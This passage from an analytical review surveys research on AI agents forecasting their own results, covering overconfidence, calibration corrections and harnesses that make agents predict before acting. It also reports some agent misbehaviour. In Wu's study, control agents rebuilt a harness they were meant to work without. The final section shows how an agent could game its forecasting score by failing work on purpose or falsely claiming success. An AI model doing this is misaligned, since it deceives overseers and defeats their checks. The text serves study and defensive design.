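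Even a few resolver errors matter when forecasters differ little in skill. Two reversed answers in 100 would give a perfect forecaster a score of 0.02 instead of 0, which is more than the gap of 0.015 between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The ranking may still be correct, because both models were scored with the same errors, but the scores are not accurate to three decimal places.

A question can also be resolved correctly and still be a poor measure of what it is meant to test. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) give models a frozen collection of evidence about research papers and ask them to predict later outcomes, such as which of four papers will have the most citations. A program can check the answer exactly, but the benchmark is meant to test judgment of scientific ideas, and citations are only a rough proxy for an idea's quality. Ye and colleagues therefore call their approach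 "semi-verifiable". The 500 hidden queries are likewise only a rough proxy for the company's daily use of its database.

### Scoring on a public ledger

*Foresight Arena* automates commitment, resolution and scoring on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. In each round, an agent gives probabilities for about seven Polymarket questions. It submits a hash of them before the deadline and reveals the probabilities afterwards, and a program on the ledger checks that they match the hash. The program later reads the outcomes from the same public record that Polymarket uses and calculates the scores, and an outsider can repeat every step.

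Each agent receives a Brier score and an "Alpha Score", which is the Brier score of the market's prices at the deadline minus the agent's own. An agent that copies those prices gets an Alpha Score of zero. The market is hard to beat because its prices already reflect the views of professional traders.

The limit of one forecast per round applies to each agent, and anyone can register a new address for free, so an operator could still enter fifty agents and later advertise the luckiest one.

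The system is running, but the leaderboard in the April 2026 paper comes from a simulation that uses the names of real models only as placeholders. The three best simulated agents beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005 over 350 forecasts, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The simulation shows how the scoring behaves but doesn't measure how well Claude or GPT forecasts.

### From world events to an agent's own work

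The same formulas can score predictions about elections and database engines. However, the proof that honest predictions get the best expected score assumes that the true probability is fixed, and an agent can change the probability that its own work succeeds.

Results about models' forecasting skill carry over much less well. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, reports that professional forecasters beat bots at predicting world events by a large margin in each of four quarterly tournaments and still led individual bots in May 2026. But the models' probabilities are at least roughly calibrated. GPT-5's calibration error of 0.018 in the FutureSearch study is an average of squared gaps between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, so the average gap was at most √0.018, or about 13 percentage points.

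Agents forecasting their own success do worse. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 agents were overconfident on all five benchmarks, by an average of 24 to 66 points depending on the benchmark and method. The comparison is loose because the models, tasks and ways of asking all differed. Still, a company that relied on GPT-5's record on world events would probably trust a similar agent's forecasts of its own work too much.

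Agents can hedge as well as be overconfident. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) asked a supervising agent to read finished data analyses and estimate how many of 100 slightly different reruns would give a more positive answer. The agent hedged, with most of its estimates falling between 30 and 70. The correlation between its estimates and the results of actual reruns was 0.34 where the data contained a real effect and 0.18 where it did not. Lowering all the estimates would not have made them better at showing which conclusions were fragile.

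## How well do agents predict their own results?

The database agent has to judge two things to predict how its engine will do on the hidden queries: how fast the engine runs on the sample queries, and how much of that gain will carry over. It can measure the speed, but to estimate the carry-over it has to guess what its own tests have missed. OWE-Bench, the set of long engineering tasks that includes the graph database, asked models for both predictions.

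### The gap between practice and hidden cases

Cole and colleagues ran fourteen models eight times on each of the 26 tasks, for 2,912 trials in all. Experts wrote the tasks, which range from speeding up software to designing an electric aircraft and training a small language model. The agent receives a starting solution, documentation and some practice cases or data, but no pass mark, so it has to decide when the work is good enough. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 54.6 out of 100.

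Cole and colleagues call the difference between the practice score and the hidden score the *deployment gap*. It averaged 18 points. Thirteen of the models had gaps between 10 and 22 points, and Gemini 4 Argon had a gap of 35. In one task, agents had to turn drawings of machine parts into 3D models. Argon's best attempt rebuilt two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 out of 1 on a hidden flange and 0 on a hidden bracket.

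A gap doesn't prove that the agent tailored its work to the practice cases. The hidden cases may be harder, and the gap also depends on how closely the practice cases resemble them. In two tasks, the practice data came from different machines or regions than the hidden data, and the gap was 67 to 70 points. Without those two tasks, the average gap falls to 12 points.

| Practice cases | Tasks | Average gap | Share of the gap that models expected |
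|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn the same way as the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 points | About a fifth |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 points | 55% |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 23.8 points | 27% |

Other benchmarks show similar gaps. When coding agents in *AgentSWE* tried to improve an existing agent, the version they chose gained 13.1 points on development cases but only 1.8 on held-out cases from the same pool. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in stages. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing, only 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, and this fell to 24.5% when the previous stage had failed.

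### Forecasts that were 21 points too high

For each OWE-Bench trial, Cole and colleagues gave the model that had done the work the task instructions and the full log of its run. In a single call without tools, the model forecast its practice score and its hidden score, with a median and an 80% range for the hidden score. In the prompt, the researchers pointed out the difference between practice and hidden cases and asked for the main risk. This wording should if anything have lowered the forecasts.

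All fourteen models overestimated their hidden scores, by an average of 21 points. Argon overshot the most, by 40 points. Beam 1.0 overshot the least, by 13 points, but it averaged only 3.3 points on the whole benchmark, so its forecasts were still several times too high. The 80% ranges contained the hidden score in 55% of runs. The score fell below the range in 44% of runs and above it in about 1%, whereas unbiased ranges would miss about equally often on each side.

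The overshoot has two parts, because a model can be wrong about its practice score and about the gap:

overshoot = (forecast practice score − actual practice score) + (actual gap − expected gap)

The models predicted an average gap of 5.5 points, but the actual gap was 17.6. Underestimating the gap accounts for about 12 of the 21 points, and the other 9 must come from overestimating the practice score. On 14 tasks, the models predicted their practice scores to within 5 points on average but still predicted a gap of 7 points when the actual gap was 20. Cole and colleagues chose those 14 tasks after seeing the results, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall figures.

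The criteria for supporting the claim that agents can't tell whether their work will hold up were set before any forecasts were read. The forecasts had to exceed the hidden scores, and the models had to predict less than half of the gap between practice and hidden scores where that gap was largest. The forecasts met the first condition. They met the second on tasks where the practice and hidden cases differed by design (27%), but narrowly missed it on tasks where the practice cases came with answers (55%). The latter group has only four tasks, so one unusual task could have moved its figure across the 50% line. Still, the models seem to have partly anticipated that having the answers would inflate their practice scores.

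The benchmark may exaggerate how overconfident agents are in ordinary work. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which frontier agents already did well, so a forecaster with sensible expectations for typical engineering jobs would be too optimistic about these. The models also made their forecasts from the log after the run, not when they submitted the work. But the estimates agents made during the work were no better. Claude Opus 5.5 searched every log for such estimates and found them in 89% of runs. On average, they were 25 points too high.

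Agents that knew more about their practice scores, or raised more concerns about the hidden cases, were little better at predicting their hidden scores. Those that had measured their practice scores still overestimated their hidden scores by 18.5 points. In half the runs the agent named a risk that its work would not generalise, but its forecasts were as over-optimistic as those in the other runs. Cole and colleagues also gave agents another hour on finished work and told some of them to validate every change on the practice cases. The agents told to validate resubmitted the original unchanged more often (18% of runs against 3%), but their hidden scores were no better. In nearly nine out of ten runs that made the work worse, the practice score had held steady or risen.

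The forecasts were much better at comparing attempts. If a company runs the same job eight times and has to choose one result, the average hidden score is 25.8 for a random choice and 38.0 for the best attempt in hindsight. Choosing by the model's forecasts achieved 41% of the possible gain over a random choice, and choosing by practice scores achieved 50% on the same attempts. A company that can compute practice scores doesn't need the forecasts to choose an attempt, but they could help a company that can't. Forecasts that are 21 points too high would still work for this, because an error common to all eight attempts doesn't change their order.

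### Predicting without a simulator

*ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 problems in computer architecture, such as deciding which data a processor should keep in its cache. In the hardest setting, the agent receives the constraints and a description of the workload but no simulator, so unlike the OWE-Bench forecasters, it has no measurements to read. It writes its own model of performance, uses it to compare designs, and submits one design with a predicted result and a range. A simulator then measures the design.

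| Agent | Designs with a prediction | Median error | Ranges that contained the result | Designs overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 of 20 | 93% | 15% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 of 20 | 81% | 22% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 17 of 20 | 96% | 0% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 of 20 | 99% | 12% | 100% |

Each agent tried each problem once. The percentages for the ranges amount to about 7 hits in 62 predictions, so the differences between agents mean little. The overall hit rate is still very low.

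These errors are also larger than they may look, because they are calculated as a percentage of the measured result. When a lower number is better, an optimistic prediction can never be more than 100% wrong by this measure. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that a communication scheme would take 25,800 cycles, and the simulator measured 218,500. That is an error of 88%, although the measured result was more than eight times the prediction.

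An agent can misjudge the size of a result and still choose well if it knows which design is better. In one problem, GPT-5.5 predicted that its memory controller would deliver 41.8 gigabytes per second, against 38.6 for the standard design. The simulator measured 62.9 for the agent's design and 72.5 for the standard one. The agent had underestimated its own design but wrongly predicted that it would beat the standard one. Of the 56 designs that ran and met the constraints, 31 were worse than the standard design, and in 19 cases the agent had predicted an improvement.

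The performance models that agents wrote were little help in ranking designs. Wang and colleagues compared their rankings with the simulator's, using a measure on which 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. GPT-5.5's models had a median of 0.20 and Gemma's 0.13. Forecasts were more useful in OWE-Bench, where they helped to choose between attempts. The studies differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that the OWE-Bench forecasts could draw on real measurements.

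### Before and after the work

More information doesn't always improve a forecast, though. Kaddour and colleagues, whose agents included the one that predicted 77% success and achieved 22%, asked for forecasts at several stages of each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic software changes that affect about four files each. The forecaster was a separate agent that used the same model as the agent that wrote the fix. It could read files but not run code.

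| Model | Actual success | Forecast after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

For all three models, forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than forecasts made after reading the finished fix. No single difference is statistically significant. For example, the score for GPT's forecasts before the work could plausibly be anything from 0.50 to 0.75. It is safer to conclude that seeing the fix gave no clear advantage.

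Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible fix distracts the reviewer from what made the task hard. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the exact name of an internal setting would be hard to find. After seeing a tidy-looking fix, the reviewer put the chance that it worked at 82%, but it failed.

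Telling reviewers to look for bugs, instead of asking them whether the fix was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points but more than doubled the cost of a review. In one case, a one-line fix that added a field to a search failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the field out and gave it 25%.

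Such cases might suggest that looking for bugs makes the forecaster better at telling failures from successes, but it could also just lower every forecast. GPT's results fit the second explanation, because its forecasts fell by about 12 points for failures and 11 for successes. Claude's fell by 16 points for failures and 8 for successes, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. Claude and Gemini may have found real faults, but with 100 tasks, neither model's difference between failures and successes is statistically significant.

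Forecasts made during the work were no more reliable. When a reviewer read Claude's work a quarter of the way through, its average estimate of the chance of success was 58%. Three-quarters of the way through, its average estimate was 17%, below the true rate. Confidence fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so a company that stopped jobs when confidence dropped would also stop some that would have succeeded.

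### When a wrong forecast costs money

In most of these experiments, the agent faced no penalty for a wrong prediction. An exception is *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), in which the researchers offered models a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. A model that accepted a contract gained one pretend dollar if its program worked and lost one if it failed. Before deciding, the model stated its chance of success, and it could look back at its earlier contracts and their results. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could do half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

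If the chance of success is p, the expected profit is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

so a model that only wants to maximise its profit should accept when p is above 50%. Overconfidence leads it to take bad contracts. If it believes it has a 60% chance but the true chance is 30%, it will accept and lose 40 cents on average.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models made roughly rational decisions given the probabilities of success they stated, but those probabilities were too high. All the models stayed overconfident, even after failing half the contracts in their visible history. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and by the fifth contract it accepted about half of the offers and made a profit.

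Sonnet already had some ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones, and that ability had not improved. A model that accepts every contract gains nothing from it, but a small drop in confidence led Sonnet to refuse the contracts it rated lowest. These results may not carry over to agents that reason at length, because the experiment used short tasks and the researchers switched off hidden reasoning to keep models from solving the task before stating a forecast.

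In another experiment, ten models worked on longer software tasks and gave a forecast after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers became less confident. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Kaddour and colleagues' forecasts came from a separate reviewer rather than the agent doing the work. In both studies, forecasts often did not improve as the work went on. In the ten-model experiment, only four models were significantly better at separating successes from failures at the end than after the first step.

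### Do newer models do better?

A better forecast from a newer model could come from an easier question, so it helps to compare the conditions first.

| Source | When the forecast was made | What the forecaster saw | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues | After the run | Task and full log | Nothing |
| Wang and colleagues | After designing, before any simulation | Workload data and its own performance model | Partly, the choice of design |
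| Kaddour and colleagues | Before, during and after the work | Task and code, then partial work or the finished fix | Nothing |
| Barkan and colleagues, contracts | Before each task | Task and earlier results | Pretend money |

Barkan and colleagues compared older and newer models on the same 1,140 short programming tasks. The Claude models became less overconfident and better at telling which tasks they could do as their general ability improved. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. On the longer tasks, models that reason before answering were no better at predicting their own results than models that don't.

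Two studies from late 2026 tested newer models on other kinds of prediction. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents how long a task would take them. Their forecasts were mostly too long, whereas people usually underestimate. This pessimism about speed contrasts with agents' tendency to be optimistic about their results.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested predictions about research. Six models each read recent papers and proposed small experiments, stating a threshold for each result and the probability of passing it. A separate agent then ran all the experiments, so the forecaster could not influence the outcome after committing. The forecasts were more accurate than always stating the base rate, but not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the registered experiments. The proposing agent had also read the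 code and searched the literature, so extra information again brought no clear gain.

The models' success rates can't be compared directly, because some models set stricter tests. In most of their experiments, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol required one end of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, which the other models rarely did. Results passed in 25% of the sound experiments these two models proposed, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

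Newer models still overestimate their own results on long engineering jobs. In OWE-Bench, the models that overestimated their hidden scores included the best performer, Claude Fable 5.2.

### Correcting a biased forecast

If an agent is always too optimistic by about the same amount, its user can correct for this. A common method is Platt scaling, which takes a set of past forecasts with known outcomes and fits two numbers, a and b, in

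corrected forecast = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

where c is the stated probability, logit(c) is ln(c / (1 − c)), and σ is the function that turns the result back into a probability. In words, b moves all the forecasts up or down, and a spreads them out or draws them together.

Suppose past forecasts were all close to 77% and the agent succeeded 22% of the time. With a set to 1, b would be about −2.47. The database agent's forecast of 80% would become 25%, a forecast of 95% would become 62%, and one of 50% would become 8%.

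Adjusting a model's stated probabilities to fit past results can greatly reduce calibration error, the average gap between stated and observed rates. When Kaddour and colleagues applied one such method, Platt scaling, to GPT's ordinary reviews, the error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Asking GPT to look for bugs had reduced it only to 0.30. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), a similar correction reduced the error from 0.618 to 0.029 when a model predicted whether it could answer factual questions without looking anything up.

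But this kind of correction can't identify which jobs will fail unless the original forecasts already contained that information. As long as *a* is positive, the correction leaves the ranking of the forecasts unchanged. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a positive value in all 22 combinations of model and task it examined. GPT's reviews had an AUROC of 0.58, so its corrected forecasts would be calibrated but mostly close to the 35% base rate. Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so they hardly distinguished between tasks.

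The correction also has to come from similar work, because even within OWE-Bench one correction doesn't fit every task. On the two tasks with practice data from other machines or regions, the models forecast hidden scores of 75 to 82, but the actual averages were 24 and 33. Subtracting 21 points would still leave those forecasts more than 20 points too high.

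## Do agents work better when they must predict before they act?

Agents are poor at forecasting how their finished work will score, and such a forecast can't be checked until it is too late to help with the job. Predictions about single actions could be more useful, because the agent learns within seconds whether each one was right. Some developers require these predictions through the *harness*, the program that runs the agent and carries out its actions.

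The database agent might predict that a new index will cut one slow query from 40 milliseconds to 10. The harness stores the prediction, adds the index, times the query and compares the measured time with the predicted one. If they differ, the harness can cancel the rest of the plan, which probably depends on the index working. It can instead log the mismatch and let the agent continue, or restrict the agent, for example by allowing only one action at a time until several predictions have come true.

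This loop could improve the agent's work. It could also reveal sooner that the agent has misunderstood the task, though that may not improve the work if the agent can't find a better explanation. Even if neither happens, the stored predictions could give other people a record to check.

### Three harnesses for the same games

Much of the work on this idea uses ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar, abstract, turn-based games that an agent has to explore to work out its goal (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Predictions are easy to check in these games because each screen is a grid of coloured cells, so a program can compare the expected screen with the real one cell by cell.

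The scoring also punishes wasted moves but not thinking. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gives the score for a completed level as

min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a the number the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. If the baseline is 20 and an agent that would have matched it plays seven more moves of a plan that has already failed, its score drops from 1 to 0.55. Stopping at the first surprise can therefore be worth a lot.

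*Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes a harness that works much like *Schema*. It cancels the rest of a plan when the agent's own model of the game makes a wrong prediction. But the agent can leave any part of the screen unpredicted. If it predicts nothing, the move goes ahead with the label "UNVERIFIED", and if its program crashes, the move goes ahead with a warning. A mistaken plan can run to the end if the agent makes no prediction about the cells that would expose the mistake.

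Banwait's agent, Sarbloh, sends sequences of moves through a function called play(), which stops as soon as an observation differs from the prediction. Sarbloh also gives the model a briefing on each screen that separates measured facts, such as which areas connect, from guesses about what each object does. Each guess comes with a one-action test. On 23 games that Banwait had not used while building the system, the measured facts were always right, but the guesses were right only 6% to 50% of the time, so an agent that treated them as facts would often have based its plans on something false.

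ASSAY has the strictest rule of the three. It refuses any action that comes without a prediction, and it lets the agent run longer sequences of actions once it has predicted correctly. Its developer reports the results in a 2026 grant application on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects. According to the application, ASSAY completed 24 of the 25 public games and scored 96.54 out of 100, which the benchmark's server confirmed, with an overhead of 8.0%. The developer doesn't say whether this overhead is in tokens, time or money. All the figures come from one campaign, and part of the grant would pay for repeating it.

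The same developer's earlier system, ARG, also made the agent commit to predictions and graded them. By the developer's account, ARG did not complete a single level in 52 runs. According to the application, ASSAY did better because of the features around the prediction rule, including checking programs that the agent writes, hard limits, and the longer sequences that it can earn. If so, the prediction rule alone was not enough to make an agent succeed. Finding out whether ASSAY needed the rule would require running ASSAY without it.

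### Why high scores don't settle the question

Kepler scored a perfect 100 on the public games with Claude Opus 5. Wu says this result does not isolate the effect of the harness, and several other things could explain a high score.

Harnesses differ in many ways unrelated to prediction. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games in both configurations of the benchmark's own harness, and the model scored 63 points higher in one than in the other. Most of the gap came from what the harness did when the conversation grew too long. Replacing old turns with a summary instead of deleting them, while still inviting the model to take notes, recovered 86% of the gap, or about 54 points. Lencevicius counted only one run per game and configuration, so the exact share is uncertain, but an effect of that size could easily hide the effect of a prediction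 rule. *Continual-ARC* (2026) reports a similarly large effect for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved 65.8% of levels in a general-purpose harness and 25.8% without one.

The systems also count different actions. Kepler's agent explores a game and writes down a solution, which a program then replays for the score. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the retained runs used 35,896 actions, but the scored levels contained 8,400. ARC Prize, the benchmark's organiser, counts exploration in its official evaluation and stops an agent at five times the human action count for a level. Kepler's score therefore measures how efficient the final solution was and is weak evidence of how quickly predictions helped the agent find it.

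Finally, the developers could test their systems on the public games as often as they liked. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* page notes that, for this reason, ARC Prize does not accept public scores as a valid measure of progress. Sarbloh reached 63.5% efficiency in one pass through the public games with its briefing switched on, but its official score on hidden games was 16.53. The two figures weight levels differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The hidden score was still nearly 14 times that of the first winner in the same competition. Banwait attributes the progress mainly to how the system presents the screen to the model, not to its play() function.

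### What happens without the rule?

To find out, researchers would need to remove the requirement to predict and keep everything else the same. Wu planned this comparison, but the control agents could access other files on the computer and rebuilt the harness they were supposed to work without. Wu therefore makes no causal claim.

Kepler's development history offers a weaker comparison. At one stage Wu added more rules, including forced resets and hard stops, and the average score fell from 97.78 to 94.01. One game, whose score dropped from 82 to 14, accounts for 2.7 of the 3.8 points lost. Two of the new rules also had conflicting conditions that left the agent unable to move. When Wu turned some of the hard stops into warnings, the average rose by 2.5 points. Other things changed at each stage, but the episode shows that a harness can hurt an agent's work by restricting it too tightly.

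*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled test. Rodionov had previously built an agent with several of these mechanisms and wanted to know which mattered. The paper compares four versions. The simplest keeps written notes on how the game works. The second must also maintain a program that simulates the game, and the third is also prompted regularly to simplify that program. The fourth must also verify the program by replaying all its past moves through it and reproducing every recorded screen exactly. Each version played the 25 public games once with each of two models at two levels of reasoning effort.

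| Model and effort | Notes only | Simulation program | With simplification | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Verification came first in every row. If all four versions were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 tries, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is much less certain. In the second row, verification beat simplification by only 0.62 points, and a single game can move the average by more than that. With GPT-5.5 at the higher effort, the verification agent got stuck and scored 4.76 on one game, while the version with notes scored 90.56 on it. If the verification agent had matched that score, its average would have been more than 3 points higher.

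After weighting for price, the verification agents used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the agents with notes. They also received ready-made templates and helper programs, so Rodionov attributes their advantage to the whole package.

With a stronger model, the agents needed less of this help. In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the version with notes completed all 183 levels and scored 95.97. Verification raised the score to 98.77 but used more than three times as many tokens. Kepler happened to get the same 95.97 with GPT-5.6 Sol, although actions are counted differently in the two scores. The model may also have seen the public games in training, but an agent clearly doesn't need a prediction rule to reach the mid-90s on these games.

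Even this study doesn't test prediction before action. Rodionov's verifier checks whether the agent's program fits moves the agent has already made. The verification agent's folder contained a program that compares each prediction with the next screen and stops at a mismatch, but none of the prompts mentioned it.

A direct test would give one model the same new tasks under at least three conditions. In the first, the agent acts freely. In the second, it states a prediction before each action, but nothing happens when the prediction is wrong. In the third, a wrong prediction stops the plan. If agents did better in the second condition than in the first, stating predictions would be useful in itself, perhaps because it makes the model think for longer. If they did better in the third than in the second, stopping the plan would add a benefit. All three conditions would need the same token budget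 and several runs per task, and the test would have to prevent agents in the first condition from rebuilding the rule, as Wu's agents did.

### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

A harness that stops at the first mismatch will catch some mistakes early, more or less by design, but the agent still has to learn from them. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) cites a large analysis of agents' logs, which found that agents ignored evidence in about two-thirds of the logs and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only about a quarter of cases.

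The agent may also lack the information it needs to find a better explanation. On one level in Wu's study, 19 sessions failed while the agent received only the settled screen after each move. When Wu also supplied the animation frames, the agent noticed that a moving object was being deflected and solved the level. Its notes from the earlier sessions may also have helped. Still, comparing predictions with settled screens could at best have revealed that the agent's model was wrong, because the deflection was visible only in the animation frames.

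*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests understanding with a single prediction at the end. An agent explores a simulated world with five kinds of equipment and can take 200 actions. It first learns a theory in which every object works independently, but some objects secretly share an identity and take turns, which makes the whole world stall at regular intervals. Near the end, the agent is told about two upcoming changes to the world. Before they happen, it commits to three whole numbers, each predicting an instrument reading from a different part of the world. Because the agent has never seen these changes, it can't repeat an earlier result.

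None of the eleven models got all three numbers right within 200 actions, and neither did two other systems running in their developers' own harnesses. A scripted solution needs only 39 actions to collect the necessary readings and commit to a prediction. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 got two numbers right and missed the third by one. The same model made the only fully correct prediction when it had 600 actions, a written description of the hidden rules, and evidence already gathered in one place.

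The agents' notes suggest that they could tell the theory they had been taught was wrong but failed to build a better one. When Li and colleagues did not describe the hidden rules, the eleven models rejected the theory in 46% of runs on average, but they never proposed the shared identities that would have replaced it.

For five of the models, Li and colleagues also added a procedure that keeps rival explanations, each with its predicted outcomes, and screens the agent's next test by which explanations it could rule out. With the world and the number of actions unchanged, agents made no experimental change to the world in 18 of 39 runs without the procedure and 5 of 39 with it. The procedure led to 0.26 more discoveries per run out of a possible 18 (uncertainty interval −0.03 to 0.56). Having the agent periodically rewrite a summary of its best explanation and the open puzzles did about as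 well (0.23 more discoveries) with a twentieth of the extra model calls. Predictions made these agents experiment more, but any gain in learning was small.

### Requiring evidence instead of a prediction

A related rule, that the agent must look before it acts, has better evidence. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ECLoop, a system for agents that fix software bugs. A language model reads the bug report and lists what the agent should examine before making certain changes. For example, the agent may have to look at every place that calls a function before editing that function. A program then follows the agent's log. If the agent proposes an edit or tries to submit its fix too early, the program holds the action and shows the agent what it still has to examine. The agent can read files and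 run searches without restriction.

Xu and colleagues ran the same agents with and without ECLoop on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. With GPT-5-mini, the success rate rose from 56.2% to 68.0% in one harness and from 40.4% to 50.8% in another. MiniMax-M2.5 started at about 75% in both harnesses and gained about 5 points in each. Token use fell slightly in all four comparisons, because the agents spent less effort on unpromising edits.

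These are the clearest performance gains from any design, but ECLoop doesn't require the agent to predict anything. It may work mainly by making agents read more of the code. The gains were also larger for the model that had the lower starting score, so a stronger model that already investigates thoroughly might benefit less.

A company could use a rule like this without waiting for better evidence on predictions. For instance, its harness could stop the database agent from submitting until the log records a run of the correctness tests on the version being submitted. That would rule out claims based on tests of an older version. As in ECLoop, the agent could still misread the output.

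### A record that others can check

Takahara and Mizoguchi designed their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol mainly so that people can follow an agent's reasoning. The agent registers each hypothesis with an observation that would test it and a probability that it is true. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence. The software lets it call a hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above, and refuted only at 0.2 or below. In one example, the agent started a hypothesis at 0.35, lowered it to 0.16 after a test, and marked it refuted. Every step goes into a hash-chained log.

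In three runs on a problem about crystal structures, agents with the protocol regularly updated their beliefs after receiving evidence. In three runs by an ordinary planning agent, 83% of the classified steps were tests and none were belief updates. The difference is partly due to the protocol supplying a tool for recording such updates, which the planning agent lacked. Takahara and Mizoguchi compared how the agents worked but did not assess whether the protocol led to better conclusions.

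The agent also decides whether its own evidence is good enough to count. No hypothesis that it initially gave a probability above 0.7 ended up below 0.5. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested its favourites hard enough. A reader can't tell which from the log, but can see the pattern and ask for a harsher test.

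*Making Software Meaningful* (2026) applies a similar rule to engineering. Its software accepts a hypothesis only with a prediction attached, and an outcome only with a comparison to that prediction. In one test case, an agent tried to make a numerical simulation run faster, a task similar to the database job. The company could use a log of this kind to tell which of the agent's changes had worked for the reason the agent gave and which had helped for some other reason.

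An outsider can check such a record more thoroughly by running the actions again. An earlier version of Kepler scored 100 on Wu's own computer but 94.42 when the benchmark's server replayed the same moves. Two of the solutions contained clicks outside the grid, which the local copy of the game had accepted but the server rejected. ASSAY's developer has released a program that checks runs from their saved files. The grant would pay for, among other things, replaying the runs in full and regrading their claims automatically.

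All of this depends on the harness recording everything, which even a hash-chained log can't guarantee. In *Hearsay* (2026), researchers made a coding harness omit or invent a model's replies in 28 runs, and the hash chain passed its check every time. Another widely used harness, SWE-agent, left out some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, though no one had tampered with it. The researchers noticed only because they kept a second log outside the harness. A company that wants to count its agent's failed predictions would also need a separate log, since a missing failure would make the agent's record look better than it was.

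## How can an agent game its own predictions?

An agent can make an accurate prediction about its own work by judging its chances well or by making the prediction come true. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecaster can't affect the outcome, but an agent can nearly always make its own work fail.

Suppose the database agent has a 70% chance of reaching the 30% target if it tries. If it tries and states 70%, its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, where lower is better. If it states 0% and submits a broken engine, its score is 0. An agent optimizing only its forecasting score would therefore break the engine.

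### Adding a reward for success

The company can add a reward b for an engine that passes the test. Trying is then worth 0.7b − 0.21 on average, and failing on purpose is worth 0, so trying pays only if b is more than 0.3. For an agent whose best success rate is p, the condition is

pb − p(1 − p) > 0, or b > 1 − p

Harder jobs therefore need larger rewards. An agent with a 22% chance of success needs a reward of more than 0.78, and a reward of at least 1 is enough for any agent whose chance is above zero.

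The effects of too small a reward could be hard to notice. With b at 0.5, the agent would do its best on jobs where its chance of success was better than even, and deliberately fail the rest. Its forecasts for the jobs it failed on purpose would be perfect, so the company might conclude that the agent was well calibrated but not very capable. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and their condition for a safe reward based on the Brier score is equivalent to b ≥ 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already proved in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that with b equal to 1, a model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

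The logarithmic score is harder to fix because its penalty has no upper limit. An agent with a 70% chance of success needs a reward of about 0.87, one with a 22% chance needs 2.4, and one with a 1% chance needs 5.6, so no single reward is enough for every agent. If the company accepts only forecasts between 1% and 99%, the penalty has a limit, and a reward of 4.6 is enough.

These figures assume that the agent loses nothing by trying. If it loses k by trying, in the same units as the reward, b has to exceed 1 − p + k/p. For an agent with a 20% chance of success and a loss of 0.1, b has to exceed 1.3. The reward must also depend on a verified outcome. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models a self-reporting agent and shows that, with any positive bonus for unverified success, the agent does best by claiming success regardless of what happened.

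### Shares in the project

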